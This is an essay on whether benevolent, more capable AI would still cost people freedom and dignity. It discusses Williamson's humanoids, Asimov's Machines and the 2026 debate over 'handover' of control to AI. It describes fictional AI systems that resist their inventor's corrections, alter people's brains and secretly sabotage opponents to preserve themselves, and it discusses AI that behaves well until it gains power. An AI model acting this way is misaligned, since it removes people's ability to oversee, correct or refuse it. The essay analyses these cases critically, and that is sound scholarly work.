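# Human autonomy and dignity under benevolent, more capable machines

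## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most writing about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) concerns machines that hurt people, whether by design, by accident or through misuse. A smaller literature, spread across philosophy, fiction and AI governance, concerns *benevolent systems*, which are machine systems that are far more capable than people and aim at their good. Some authors call them "friendly AI". The supposition is that such systems exist and succeed, so that nobody goes hungry or is in danger. The question is whether people would still lose something that matters, such as their freedom, dignity, purpose or place in the world.

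### Williamson's humanoids

Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands", published in the July 1947 issue of *Astounding Science Fiction*, is an early and unusually thorough treatment of the question. Small black robots called humanoids open a business in the town of Two Rivers. A single machine brain on a distant planet runs all of them under a rule they call the Prime Directive: "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm." They are courteous, tireless and better than people at everything. Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, tells one of them that he would rather run his own business and look after himself. It replies that this is impossible, because people no longer need to look after themselves.

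The prohibitions come gradually. The humanoids take over driving because they consider it too dangerous for human beings. They fit Underhill's house with doors that only they can open, and they take away the darts and the workshop tools. When he asks sarcastically whether he may have wooden blocks, they tell him that wood is hard and splinters, but plastic blocks are available. His wife Aurora loses her stove, her sewing needles, her novels (which deal with unhappy people) and finally her sweets, because being even slightly overweight shortens life. On a planet where the humanoids have ruled for longer, they have forbidden science because laboratories can create dangers. They also ration alcohol, supervise sex and keep every lethal object away from anyone who might want to die.

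The humanoids treat people who remain unhappy with drugs, hypnosis and brain surgery. Sledge, who invented the humanoids, learns this when a stranger breaks into his office to kill him and set people free. The humanoids take the man to an operating room. When Sledge next sees him, he is grinning in bed and knows his own name, but has no memory of the attempt. Sledge then tries to change the directive so that people may take risks and live with the results, but the humanoids stop him because he built them to resist meddling by anyone. They later operate on Sledge too, and tell Underhill that they removed a tumour. Sledge wakes up admiring whoever designed such wonderful machines. Underhill, terrified, assures the humanoid driving him home that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

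Williamson said in a 1991 interview that the feeling in the story came from his early childhood on a remote Mexican ranch, where his frightened mother kept him in a crib for too long. He loved the people who confined him, so he could not hate them.

Several different things go wrong in Two Rivers. Aurora is not allowed to cook or drive, which is a loss of *freedom*. Underhill has to call a machine to let him into his own bathroom, and the machine offers him toys. Even if it always opened the door at once, so that he never missed anything he wanted, having to call it would still be somewhat humiliating and would offend his *dignity*.

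The loss of *purpose* is clearest in their daughter Gay, who hopes to become a great musician. The humanoids let her keep her violin and give her lessons, and she plays well. But one evening she announces that she is giving it up because, however hard she works, she will never be as good as they are. *Existence* is the one thing the humanoids protect without fail, but humanity could survive indefinitely under their care and still lose the rest. Other authors consider a case Williamson leaves out, in which machines replace humanity and someone regards this as a good result.

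Some of the losses in the story come from the humanoids' flawed directive, but others come from the gap in ability between people and machines, which better instructions would not close. Sledge admits that he never meant the directive to apply so thoroughly, and an AI researcher would now call the humanoids misaligned, because they pursue safety and contentment, which are poor stand-ins for what people have reason to want. It is therefore fair to object that the story is not about benevolence at all. A better directive would spare the darts, the novels and Sledge's brain. But it would not help Gay, whose trouble is that the machines play better than she can, and it would not give Sledge any means of changing the machines if the improved directive also turned out to be wrong.

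### Granting that the machines mean well

The machines in this debate are usually superintelligent. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that far exceeds human thinking in nearly every field. Many people fear that such an intellect would enslave or destroy humanity, and much research aims to prevent this. Sparrow calls that research problem "how do we ensure that AI does not eat us", then supposes that someone has solved it and examines what problems would remain.

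There is a practical reason for assuming that the machines are benevolent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, compares building superintelligence to boarding a plane. People fly although planes sometimes crash, because a crash is unlikely and in the best case they arrive. If the best case were instead that hijackers took the plane and everyone got off alive after a few traumatic days, people could decide against the flight without knowing the odds of a crash. Similarly, if life under a benevolent system is the best that superintelligence could bring, and that life is bad, we can decide against building it without settling how likely disaster is. Luck adds in a footnote that this holds only if the other options are no worse. That condition matters because people who welcome benevolent machines often do so on the ground that human government, with its wars and poverty, is worse.

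Luck also distinguishes aligned AI from friendly AI, which many authors treat as the same. An *aligned* AI has only goals that fit properly with people's own, while a *friendly* AI is well disposed towards people but may have some goals that do not fit. The humanoids are at most friendly. Readers who think alignment is achievable may find many complaints about friendly machines irrelevant, but those complaints will matter to anyone who thinks friendliness is the most we can hope for.

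AI systems in late 2026 already match or outdo specialists in parts of mathematics, programming and research, and they carry out long tasks with little supervision, though they do not meet Bostrom's definition in every field. Real people can now be in Gay's position of being good at something that a machine does better.

### Being kept as pets

The most common image in this literature is the pet, which goes back to a remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research. Darrach (1970), in *Shaky, the first electronic person*, reported for *Life* magazine on a robot at the Stanford Research Institute and the people building similar machines. Minsky told Darrach that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years. Colleagues thought fifteen more likely, and all of these estimates were far too early. Minsky went on to say that if computers ever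 gained control, people might never get it back and would survive only if the machines allowed it. He said, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

In context, this line describes a lucky outcome after people have already lost control of the machines, though later writers quote it as a picture of the best case. Minsky had in mind a computer that runs a country's economy or its nuclear defences and comes to rank its own efficiency above its duties to people. Darrach pointed out that this would require no malice, since a machine able to write its own programs could write one that cancelled its ethical instructions. Minsky also seems to have known Williamson's fiction about such a loss of control. The science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl recalled in 1978 that Minsky had told Williamson that *The Humanoids*, the novel that followed "With Folded Hands", was the best nontechnical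 account of how real AI was likely to operate.

Darrach's article also shows that people were discussing the other losses early on. Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, worried that the work ethic might crumble too fast and leave masses of people to "the diseases of leisure". Researchers at Minsky's laboratory expected that a machine more intelligent than people would badly shake humanity's sense of its own worth, even if no catastrophe followed. Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory whom Darrach had approached for reassurance, said that in any conflict between people and machines, Quillian would be loyal to intelligent life in whatever medium it arose. That is an early statement of what some now call *successionism*, the view that it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity.

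Forty-five years after Minsky's remark, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak embraced the idea. He told a technology conference in Austin, Texas, that the thought of machines in charge had once frightened him but no longer did. According to Snyder (2015), in *Apple's co-founder*, he expected the change to take hundreds of years and to turn out "really good for humans", because machines that intelligent would know they had to preserve nature, which includes people. He also expected them to help people as their makers, the "gods originally". Critics quote his statement, reported in ITPro's *Steve Wozniak says humans will become robot pets*, that people should want to be "the family pet" and always have someone look after them. Wozniak had started feeding his dog steak and chicken every night, to treat it as he would want to be treated.

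The steak may have been a joke, but the reasoning is common, and it has a gap. A being could be very intelligent without seeing the value of keeping people, and "keeping" them could mean many things, including the way people preserve nature in reserves and zoos.

Wozniak has since backed a much more cautious position. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* lists him among the signatories of an October 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the signatories' concerns included mass unemployment,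 the erosion of human control and the "loss of freedom and dignity". Wozniak's signature does not prove that he gave up his earlier view, since someone could want a safe transition and still look forward to living as a family pet. But a pet does not control its family, so wanting to be one is hard to reconcile with demanding that superintelligence be controllable.

Both sides can agree that a dog with a kind owner may have a very good life for a dog. They disagree about whether a similar life would be good for a creature that makes its own plans. Stating this disagreement precisely requires some vocabulary.

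### Autonomy, paternalism and personhood

*Autonomy* is a person's capacity to govern their own life by their own reasons, together with the conditions for exercising it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that the person must take these reasons as their own, and that the reasons must not be the product of manipulation or other distorting forces. A person can therefore be content without being autonomous. After the operation, Sledge acts on what he now wants, but the humanoids gave him those wants.

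A person can keep the capacity for autonomy but lose the chance to exercise it. Aurora's mind is intact and she knows what she would like to do, but the humanoids have removed nearly every occasion for doing it. Autonomy can also mean a right, which requires others to leave certain decisions to the person whose life they affect. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* treats this right separately from personal autonomy, and the case of a benevolent machine shows why. The machine might leave someone's capacity intact and let them do everything they wish, without recognising any right of theirs to decide. They could then exercise their autonomy only as long as the machine saw no reason to step in.

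People can rely on others without losing their autonomy. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, notes that people may decide on reflection to bind themselves by obligations, or find that some ties are part of who they are. Someone who decides, after thinking it over, to let a machine manage their investments is still governing their own life. The case is harder when the person cannot later reverse the decision to rely on the machine.

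The humanoids judge that having his tools is not good for Underhill, though they never deny that he wants them. Acting on that judgement against his wishes is *paternalism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines it as a state or an individual interfering with someone against their will and justifying this by saying that the person will be better off or safer. Philosophers now often require only that the person has not consented. By that definition, it would also be paternalism when the humanoids added a second storey to Underhill's house while he slept.

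*Soft* paternalism interferes only when a choice is uninformed or not really voluntary. *Paternalism* (Arneson 1998) defines it roughly this way. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines it more narrowly, as the view that the state may interfere only to establish whether the person is acting knowingly and freely. *Hard* paternalism also overrides choices that are informed and voluntary. When Underhill drives into cross traffic with his mind elsewhere, a soft paternalist could justify stopping the car even without the danger to others. Aurora knows perfectly well what sweets do, so taking them from her is hard paternalism.

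The distinction between soft and hard paternalism works fairly well between people, who know roughly the same things, but less well when one party knows vastly more. A humanoid tells Underhill that he, like other human beings, lacks "discrimination of good and evil". If a system is allowed to judge which choices are informed enough to count, it could find that none are, and soft paternalism would then permit everything that hard paternalism does.

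*Personhood* is the status of being a person, with the moral or legal claims that go with it. Reath holds that autonomy is deeply embedded in the modern notion of the person. If that is right, a machine that takes over someone's decisions affects their standing as a person as well as their convenience. If personhood depends on capacities such as reflection and choice, the stranger who came to kill Sledge lost part of it in the operation, though he kept his name and his health. If being human is enough, he is as much a person as before, and the humanoids have wronged a person. A view that bases personhood on capacities may also have to count the machines as persons.

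### The senses of dignity

*Dignity* is the worth or standing that entitles a human being to a certain kind of respect. Debes (2023), in *Dignity*, describes the usual academic and legal sense as a basic worth or status supposed to belong to all persons equally. International law relies on this sense. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* cites the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, whose rights "derive from the inherent dignity of the human person".

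On this understanding, nobody earns dignity or can forfeit it, so no machine could take it away. A machine could only fail to respect it, as the humanoids do when they rewrite a man's memory to make him cheerful. Anyone who warns that people would lose their dignity under benevolent machines must mean either that the machines would violate it or that people would lose dignity in another sense of the word.

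In an older sense of the word, dignity can literally be lost. According to Debes's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "dignity" mostly meant rank until about 1830 to 1850, and Samuel Johnson's dictionary of 1755 defined it as a "rank of elevation". Rank depends on who else is present and on how they treat one another, so it can fall. The pet comparison draws on this sense of dignity as rank, and so did the researchers who told Darrach about the coming shock to human self-worth. Whether humanity should mind a fall in rank is a separate question. All humans could fall by the same amount and remain one another's equals, and a person whose self-respect never depended on belonging to the cleverest species might lose very little.

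People also use "dignity" to mean composure and self-respect in conduct, or living conditions fit for a human being, as when they call extreme poverty an affront to dignity. Benevolent machines could end poverty and the many degrading conditions that come with it, but they could also produce evenings like Underhill's, in which a grown man is warm, well fed and unable to work his own bath taps. Writers who don't specify which sense of dignity they mean can seem to prove more than they do, for instance by concluding that people would have less worth because they would no longer be the most capable beings.

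### Where the positions part

Some people would accept the humanoids' offer if the terms were better. Advocates of *handover*, which means deliberately giving AI systems control over the direction of human society, expect AI to rule more wisely and kindly than people have. Their case became openly disputed in 2026. Sparrow answers that even kind rule is *domination*, which means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the power is used. Luck doubts that domination by a friendly machine has to be so bad. Other critics are less concerned with power. Some hold that managing people for their own good denies them the respect they are due as persons, however well the management goes. Others fear that people would end up like Gay with her violin, with nothing left to do that needed doing. Successionists ask why the future should belong to humans in particular.

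These positions draw on different values, but they also rest on claims that people can examine separately. One concerns when a protector may override a person's choices, and whether greater wisdom gives it more right to do so. Another concerns whether people could keep a working check on machines more capable than themselves. Many objections to benevolent rule weaken if they could, and the case for trusting it has to be much stronger if they could not. A third concerns how help and provision affect the people who receive them, which is partly a matter of observation. No one has lived under a benevolent system, but many people have worked with machines that do part of their thinking, depended on others for their care, or had no need to earn a living.

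## The case for letting benevolent machines govern

Most people who favour handover say they want it for the sake of human beings. Scott Alexander, an essayist with a large following among people who work on AI, defended the idea in October 2026 in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, his essay starts by separating handover from successionism, two views that critics tend to confuse. Almost nobody in AI safety supports successionism, which would sacrifice human interests if necessary. Handoverists put human interests first but think that aligned AIs in positions of control may serve those interests best, a view Alexander finds plausible.

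Handoverists and many of their critics both want people's lives to go well. They disagree about whether people should be in charge to achieve that, and about whether being in charge is itself part of a life going well.

### Forms that handover could take

Alexander distinguishes five versions of handover, which he calls "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". The labels suggest very different amounts of power, and only "God" suggests power without limits. Turkey's army several times removed elected governments that it accused of betraying Kemalism, the republic's founding ideology. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave politics to people and step in only when they crossed certain lines. A night-watchman state, in political theory, only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. "President Claude" is named after Anthropic's AI model, and presidents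 usually have limited powers. Members of a parliament have to reach agreement with one another.

Someone could therefore accept one version and reject another. Under a night watchman, people would still run their own schools, businesses and elections, and make their own mistakes. But even a night watchman has to be stronger than any army that might challenge it, so if people came to regret the arrangement, they would find it almost as hard to remove as a machine that decided much more.

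In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) says that Alexander seems to prefer the version he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity than give it one. He suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Teslo regards the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, as the most concrete account of handover. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group, and its scenario describes what it thinks governments should do, which it calls Plan A. The steps that lead up to superintelligence are as follows:

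1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence.
2. AI companies make all their research public, so that governments can see what is happening and enforce limits.
3. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Countries also enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a deterrent modelled on the nuclear one, in which the thing at risk is the hardware that AI runs on.
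4. The companies increase their systems' abilities slowly and together. Researchers use the extra time to solve alignment, while governments spread the technology's power widely and try to keep the process reversible.
5. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have arrived in 2030.

This order fits Alexander's condition, since people in the middle of a race could hardly satisfy themselves that an AI was fully aligned. But the delay doesn't preserve ordinary life. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, so most people lose their economic role years before anyone has to decide what a superintelligence may do.

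Plan A recommends policies but presents their effects as predictions, so a reader could support the treaty without welcoming everything that comes after it. When announcing the scenario, the AI Futures Project described it as "the least bad plan we currently know of", while Alexander called it a "wish list" in *Introducing Plan A*.

### The argument that machines would govern better

The simplest argument for letting machines govern is that the state is a service provider, and people may automate it like any other. Governments process tax returns, settle disputes, maintain roads and decide who qualifies for a pension. If a machine did these things faster, more fairly and without taking bribes, it is hard to see why anyone should insist on a human official.

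This argument is convincing for administration. But a government also decides what its services are for, and it can force people to comply. People who dislike their bank can switch to another, but they could not leave a world government run by a superintelligence. Automating the pensions office is therefore very different from letting a machine decide how much of a country's wealth should go to the old.

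Alexander's preferred version does include decisions of that kind, and one argument for it goes roughly like this. Suppose an AI is fully aligned and foresees consequences much better than people do. If people want to do something different from what the AI would choose, either they have misjudged what would serve them or the AI has missed something they care about. Full alignment and superior judgement rule out the second possibility, at least in nearly all cases, so overruling the AI would make things worse by people's own standards.

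The obvious exception is that people may care about making the choice themselves. A handoverist can reply that a fully aligned AI would know this and leave them as many decisions as they really wanted. It would give Underhill his tools back. It might even decide to let people govern themselves in most matters and step in only to prevent catastrophes.

The argument depends heavily on *full* alignment. A nearly aligned system would come with no such guarantee, and it would have the power to act on its remaining errors. It is also unclear whose goals the AI should fit. People want incompatible things for religion, land, families and the unborn, so even a perfectly well-meaning AI would have to favour some goals over others. Human governments do this too, usually with less information and often in favour of the powerful. But an AI that makes these choices is doing politics as well as providing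 a service, and the people who lose out may reasonably ask who authorised it to decide.

Isaac Asimov imagined this kind of government in his 1950 story "The Evitable Conflict". By 2052, four great computers called the Machines manage the economies of the world's four regions. War and serious want have disappeared. Human officials remain in office and act on the Machines' advice. Stephen Byerley, who holds the highest office on Earth, worries about some small failures: a steel company has produced too much, a canal is behind schedule, and a mercury mine is doing badly. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, an anti-machine movement, are sabotaging the system by ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw them.

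The robot psychologist Susan Calvin gives Byerley a different explanation. The Machines already expect some people to disobey and can correct for it, so the failures must be deliberate. Each one does slight damage and reduces the influence of someone who opposes the Machines. The Machines must not let humanity come to harm, and they have concluded that losing them would harm it, so they are protecting themselves as gently as they can. They keep this secret because the truth would hurt people's pride. When Byerley objects that humanity has then lost its say in its own future, Calvin answers, "It never had any, really." She argues that people were always at the mercy of climate, war and economic forces they did not understand, and that the Machines now understand those forces and wish people well.

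Asimov's Machines are much better rulers than the humanoids, because they do not confine anyone, operate on anyone's brain or take away anyone's darts. People who oppose the Machines lose their positions but carry on with their lives. Most people never notice that they have stopped governing themselves, which a handoverist could take as evidence that they have lost little of value. But the secrecy is a serious defect if consent matters, because people cannot agree to or refuse an arrangement they don't know exists.

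### The argument from human misrule

A person can doubt that machines would rule especially well and still prefer them to the likely human alternative. Luck's comparison with the plane allows for this, since it holds only if the other options are no worse. Human governments have caused famines, purges and world wars, and superintelligence under human command could make a bad government much harder to resist.

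*AI 2040* describes how this might happen. Suppose that AI companies race ahead and somehow manage to align their systems. A tiny group of people, or even one person, could then control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The systems would present their owners with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world. The AI Futures Project regards this as a catastrophe even though every machine does as it is told.

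"Human control" in that situation means control by particular humans. Supporters of handing power to AI can argue that an AI which cares about everyone and refuses to serve any faction would be safer than an obedient one controlled by a president or a chief executive. Such an AI would have no relatives to enrich and no reason to steal an election. The argument requires only that the AI be a better ruler than the people who would otherwise hold power.

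However, those same people would probably build the machine ruler. If a small group can't be trusted to command a superintelligence, it isn't clear why anyone should trust that group to decide what a superintelligence will care about for the rest of history. An owner could describe a system as impartial when it reflected the owner's own politics, perhaps without realising it. Open research and many competing developers, as in Plan A, would make that harder. They would also make power over AI less concentrated, which would weaken one reason for handing control to a machine.

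### The argument that nothing else is stable

Some people dislike the idea of handover but expect it anyway. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that handover was not his preferred outcome, but that he could not see "any other option" once superintelligence existed. He also said that nobody could now stop superintelligence from being built. He considered permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI much better than everyone dying, which was the outcome he feared most.

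Supporters of this view argue that someone will build superintelligence, and that people who insist on checking and approving what their systems do will be slower than rivals who let the systems act alone. Companies and countries will therefore give up more and more control to keep up, whatever they originally intended, until machines make all the decisions that matter. If machines are going to rule in any case, they argue, it is better to choose well-meaning ones deliberately than to end up with whichever ones win.

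*Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a related observation from an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon". Roon writes that it is easy to oppose handing things over in principle, but that for decades the organisations that did best were those that bet on machines. Whatever their initial goals, roon says, organisations come to give "more of oneself" to that future. This is an industry insider's impression, and past success from adopting computers doesn't show that giving up control of a country would work as well, but it does describe a pressure that good intentions would not remove.

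Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long-running newsletter about AI, accepts much of this reasoning but rejects handover. He says every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or would quickly fall apart, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. He thinks most AI companies and their leaders know that handover is deeply unwanted, have nothing better to propose, and talk vaguely about democracy in the hope that people and wiser AIs will work something out later. He would welcome a better plan.

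Mowshowitz and the employee whom Teslo quotes both think that people would not stay in charge of superintelligence for long. They disagree about whether anyone can still stop it from being built. The argument from instability therefore gives no reason to *want* superintelligence. At most it bears on what people should do if superintelligence is inevitable, and that is open to dispute. Plan A says a treaty could delay superintelligence by ten years, and governments that could enforce such a delay might be able to extend it. But a ban has to hold everywhere and indefinitely, and one determined violator could be enough to end it.

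Others reject the claim that people must lose control. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use AI to monitor other AIs, and that aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. He adds that the present course would not achieve this. Mowshowitz thinks the proposal would require a cap on the speed of progress, and says Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh, a technology commentator, expects billions of AIs working for billions of people instead of one or two in charge. This would avoid a single ruler but would not by itself keep people in control, because the AIs could bargain mainly with one another.

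### Self-determination, consent and proof

Teslo's main objection is that even a successful handover would leave people as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decided. She asks what democracy could mean in such a world, and when most of humanity is supposed to have agreed to it.

Even if large majorities in every country voted to be governed by the machine, the result would bind those who voted against it and everyone born afterwards without their consent. Defenders of handover can fairly point out that nobody alive chose the constitution of the United States either. But Americans can amend their constitution, and have done so many times. If people could also amend or end a handover, most of the objection from consent would disappear.

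This reply clashes with the argument from instability. If people are too slow and too weak to control a superintelligence, they are also too weak to take power back from one that doesn't want to return it. A truly benevolent system might step down willingly, but then the right to reverse the decision would depend on the machine's character, which the right was supposed to protect people against. Handoverists who promise reversibility therefore need to explain how people would keep enough power to insist on it, and why they could not use that power to remain in charge.

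Calvin's remark that humanity never had a say suggests a different answer to Teslo. No single voter steers a country now, and nobody steers the world. Collective self-government is partial and often disappointing, but people have abolished slavery, extended the vote and thrown out governments they had come to hate, all without understanding every economic force acting on them. They needed to be able to see that something was wrong and act on it together. Asimov's Machines take that ability away by quietly moving their opponents aside. Sparrow asks, under the name of domination, whether living at the mercy of a kind ruler is a harm in itself.

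Handover also requires people to know that the system is benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they could ever find out. Alexander's condition is that people determine the AI's alignment "to our own satisfaction", but they could be satisfied and still be wrong. A system that wanted power for other reasons would also have good reason to behave well until it had power, so good behaviour beforehand would not show that it was benevolent. Good results afterwards would not settle the matter either. When Byerley looks at a late canal and a failing mine, he cannot tell whether the cause is sabotage, a fault or wise government, and he has to rely on an expert's deduction about what the Machines must be thinking. Calvin admits that people do not know what the ultimate good of humanity would involve, so they could not check whether the Machines were bringing it about.

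A handoverist may answer that this standard is too high. Nobody proves that a prime minister is benevolent before the election, and people trust surgeons and pilots on evidence that falls well short of certainty. That is true, but people accept uncertain evidence about politicians because terms of office end, rivals watch them closely and even dictators die. People might never get the chance to correct a mistake about a permanent ruler, so the evidence would have to be much better than what they now demand of those who govern them. How much better depends on the alternative. Someone who thinks the realistic choice is between a probably benevolent AI and human extinction will rationally accept weaker proof than someone who thinks humanity can wait.

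### What the public wants

Connor Williams, a critic of handover, writes in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) that the idea is "extremely unpopular" with the general public. Polls on related questions are more mixed. In a survey published in 2021, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries about replacing some members of their national parliament with an AI that would have access to their data. Among Europeans, 51% were in favour. Support reached 66% in Spain and 75% in China, while 69% of people in Britain and 60% of Americans were against.

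These answers suggest that many people are fed up enough with politicians to consider a machine instead, but they do not show support for full handover. The question concerned only some of the seats in a parliament, with humans holding the rest, and respondents could assume that a later parliament might take those seats back. The survey also predates the chatbots through which most people have since come to know AI, so opinions may have changed a lot in either direction.

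More recent polling concerns whether to build superintelligence at all. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement that Wozniak signed, reported on a survey of 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. The institute campaigns for restrictions and chose the questions, so the results call for some caution, though the gap is wide. An AI that people had proven controllable would still be under their control. Someone who gave the majority answer might agree to hand over control later, but was not asking for that in the survey.

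### The dispute over Anthropic

Handover became a public controversy in November 2026, partly because of who was thought to believe in it. Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November. Five days later the venture capitalist Bill Gurley told a large audience on X that everyone thinking about AI should know the word "handoverism". On 19 November Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has shaped much of AI safety, had lost its distance from the AI companies and become too receptive to handover.

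It is uncertain how common this view is. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. Teslo had been in San Francisco for three weeks and was going by conversations, so this is an informed guess. As Parekh reports it, the estimate also seems to cover people who are resigned to handover as well as those who welcome it, so it could include the employee who called handover "not my preferred outcome". Williams makes a stronger claim by repeating the figure as the proportion who *support* handover, which would hardly include that employee.

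On 25 November the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives at rival companies objected to an idea they said was widespread at Anthropic, namely that people should let superintelligent systems take over "some decision-making power". Critics called this a slippery slope towards giving up free will. In response to the report, Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, pointed to a product vision slide from Anthropic, several years old, that had surfaced in a lawsuit. The slide described the better world the company hoped for as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

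The report is weaker evidence than it may sound. Surrendering some decision-making power could mean almost anything, and Mowshowitz points out that people already do it when they let an AI write code. He also thinks the reference to "top AI executives" largely reflected a message that OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was promoting. The slide is more striking, but a phrase in an old presentation could be a joke, one employee's enthusiasm or a sincere plan. A god in a box is also contained, so the phrase is an odd description of a ruler that nobody can restrain.

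Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. A fuller account in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网, *Anthropic CEO怒斥让AI接管人类意志说法荒谬，并讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), reports him as saying that the argument against autocracy applies word for word to government by AI, and that giving AI the power to govern is a bad idea. He is directly rejecting the argument from better outcomes, since people who defend autocracy also promise efficiency and security.

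Amodei distinguished handing over human will as a whole from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. He suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human intervention, might need limits. He also accused his rivals of posturing, because they talked about human control while selling products that automated work much as his own did.

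Williams did not believe the denial, and argued on 5 December that support for handover was a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Some evidence supports this argument. Parekh notes that Amodei once named Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which benevolent AI "Minds" run a society of plenty, as the closest picture of a good future. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". The Straits Times pointed out in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that Amodei's reply did not address his own earlier remarks on the subject.

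None of this shows that the denial was insincere. A person can admire life in the Culture without wanting to install its government, and expecting a handoff is different from recommending one. Brown's views are also not Amodei's. Mowshowitz, who is no defender of the company's plans, found the denial consistent with Amodei's public record. The closest he found to a counterexample was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. Still, Amodei was speaking for himself, so his post cannot settle what his employees think, which was the subject of the Axios report.

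Lovely, a journalist, objected on different grounds. Amodei says legitimate democratic processes should govern AI, but Lovely thinks any such process would begin by asking whether to build machines that can replace people's labour, and nobody has held that vote. Amodei told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by democratic governments, but said it would take years. He has written that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2027. If both estimates are right, the technology will come before the institutions meant to give people a say in it.

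Mowshowitz asks whether the companies' plans would amount to rule by well-meaning AIs, whatever their leaders say they want. In early November, Anthropic held that it would not be safe to let Claude build the next generation of leading models by itself without meaningful human oversight and understanding. The company also said that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code in September.

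## The case that benevolent rule still takes away freedom

Amodei does not want people to give up self-determination for better government. But if a machine treated people well and mostly left them alone, they might wonder what they had given up. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which takes its name from ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party, think these people would have lost their freedom, even if the machine never stopped anyone from doing anything.

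### Freedom and masters

On the most familiar view, people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty, and philosophers now often call it *freedom as non-interference*. It fits well with the service-provider view of the state, since by this standard a machine that provided good services and interfered with nobody would leave everyone free.

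Republicans believe in *freedom as non-domination*. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, traces this idea to the Romans, for whom the opposite of a free person was a slave. An indulgent master might let a slave do as he pleased all day, but the slave was still not free, because he could do these things only as long as the master allowed it. Sparrow and Luck both use the definition that Pettit, the leading modern defender of the view, gave in 1997. One party dominates another to the extent that:

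1. it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
2. it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
3. the interference would affect choices that the other is in a position to make.

Pettit now defines interference as removing, penalizing or misrepresenting one of a person's options, or credibly threatening to do so. A machine much cleverer than people could therefore interfere with them without using force, just by deceiving them, and they might never notice.

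In this theory, power is "arbitrary" when its holder can choose whether to use it and the people subject to it have no control over that choice. The word does not mean capricious or unfair, so even a wise and kindly decision can be an exercise of arbitrary power. The third condition matters because some choices are more important than others. Pettit is mainly concerned with the *basic liberties*, such as speaking one's mind, managing one's own affairs and choosing where to live.

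Pettit gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about the government but who, at election time, lets the worker say whatever they like. If freedom is the absence of interference, the worker is free to speak, because nobody has interfered. On Pettit's view the worker has latitude but not liberty, because they speak by the employer's permission. A law against political dismissals would make the worker free, even if nobody in the office behaved any differently.

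Under Pettit's *eyeball test*, people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. A timid worker with full legal protection passes even if they feel nervous, because the test depends on whether they have good reason to be afraid. For the same reason, a worker without protection fails however bold they are.

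People can also accept interference without having a master. In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, on condition that the friend returns it only after a day's notice. The friend restricts the drinker's choices, but on the drinker's terms. If the friend kept the key for longer out of concern for the drinker's health, that would be domination. A machine could also hold the key, so under this theory a machine that restrains people as those people have instructed does not dominate them.

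### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow applies this theory to friendly superintelligence. In a slightly condensed version of the form that Luck gives it, the argument goes like this:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If they should want to be free, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything that is able to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them, whether or not it ever interferes.
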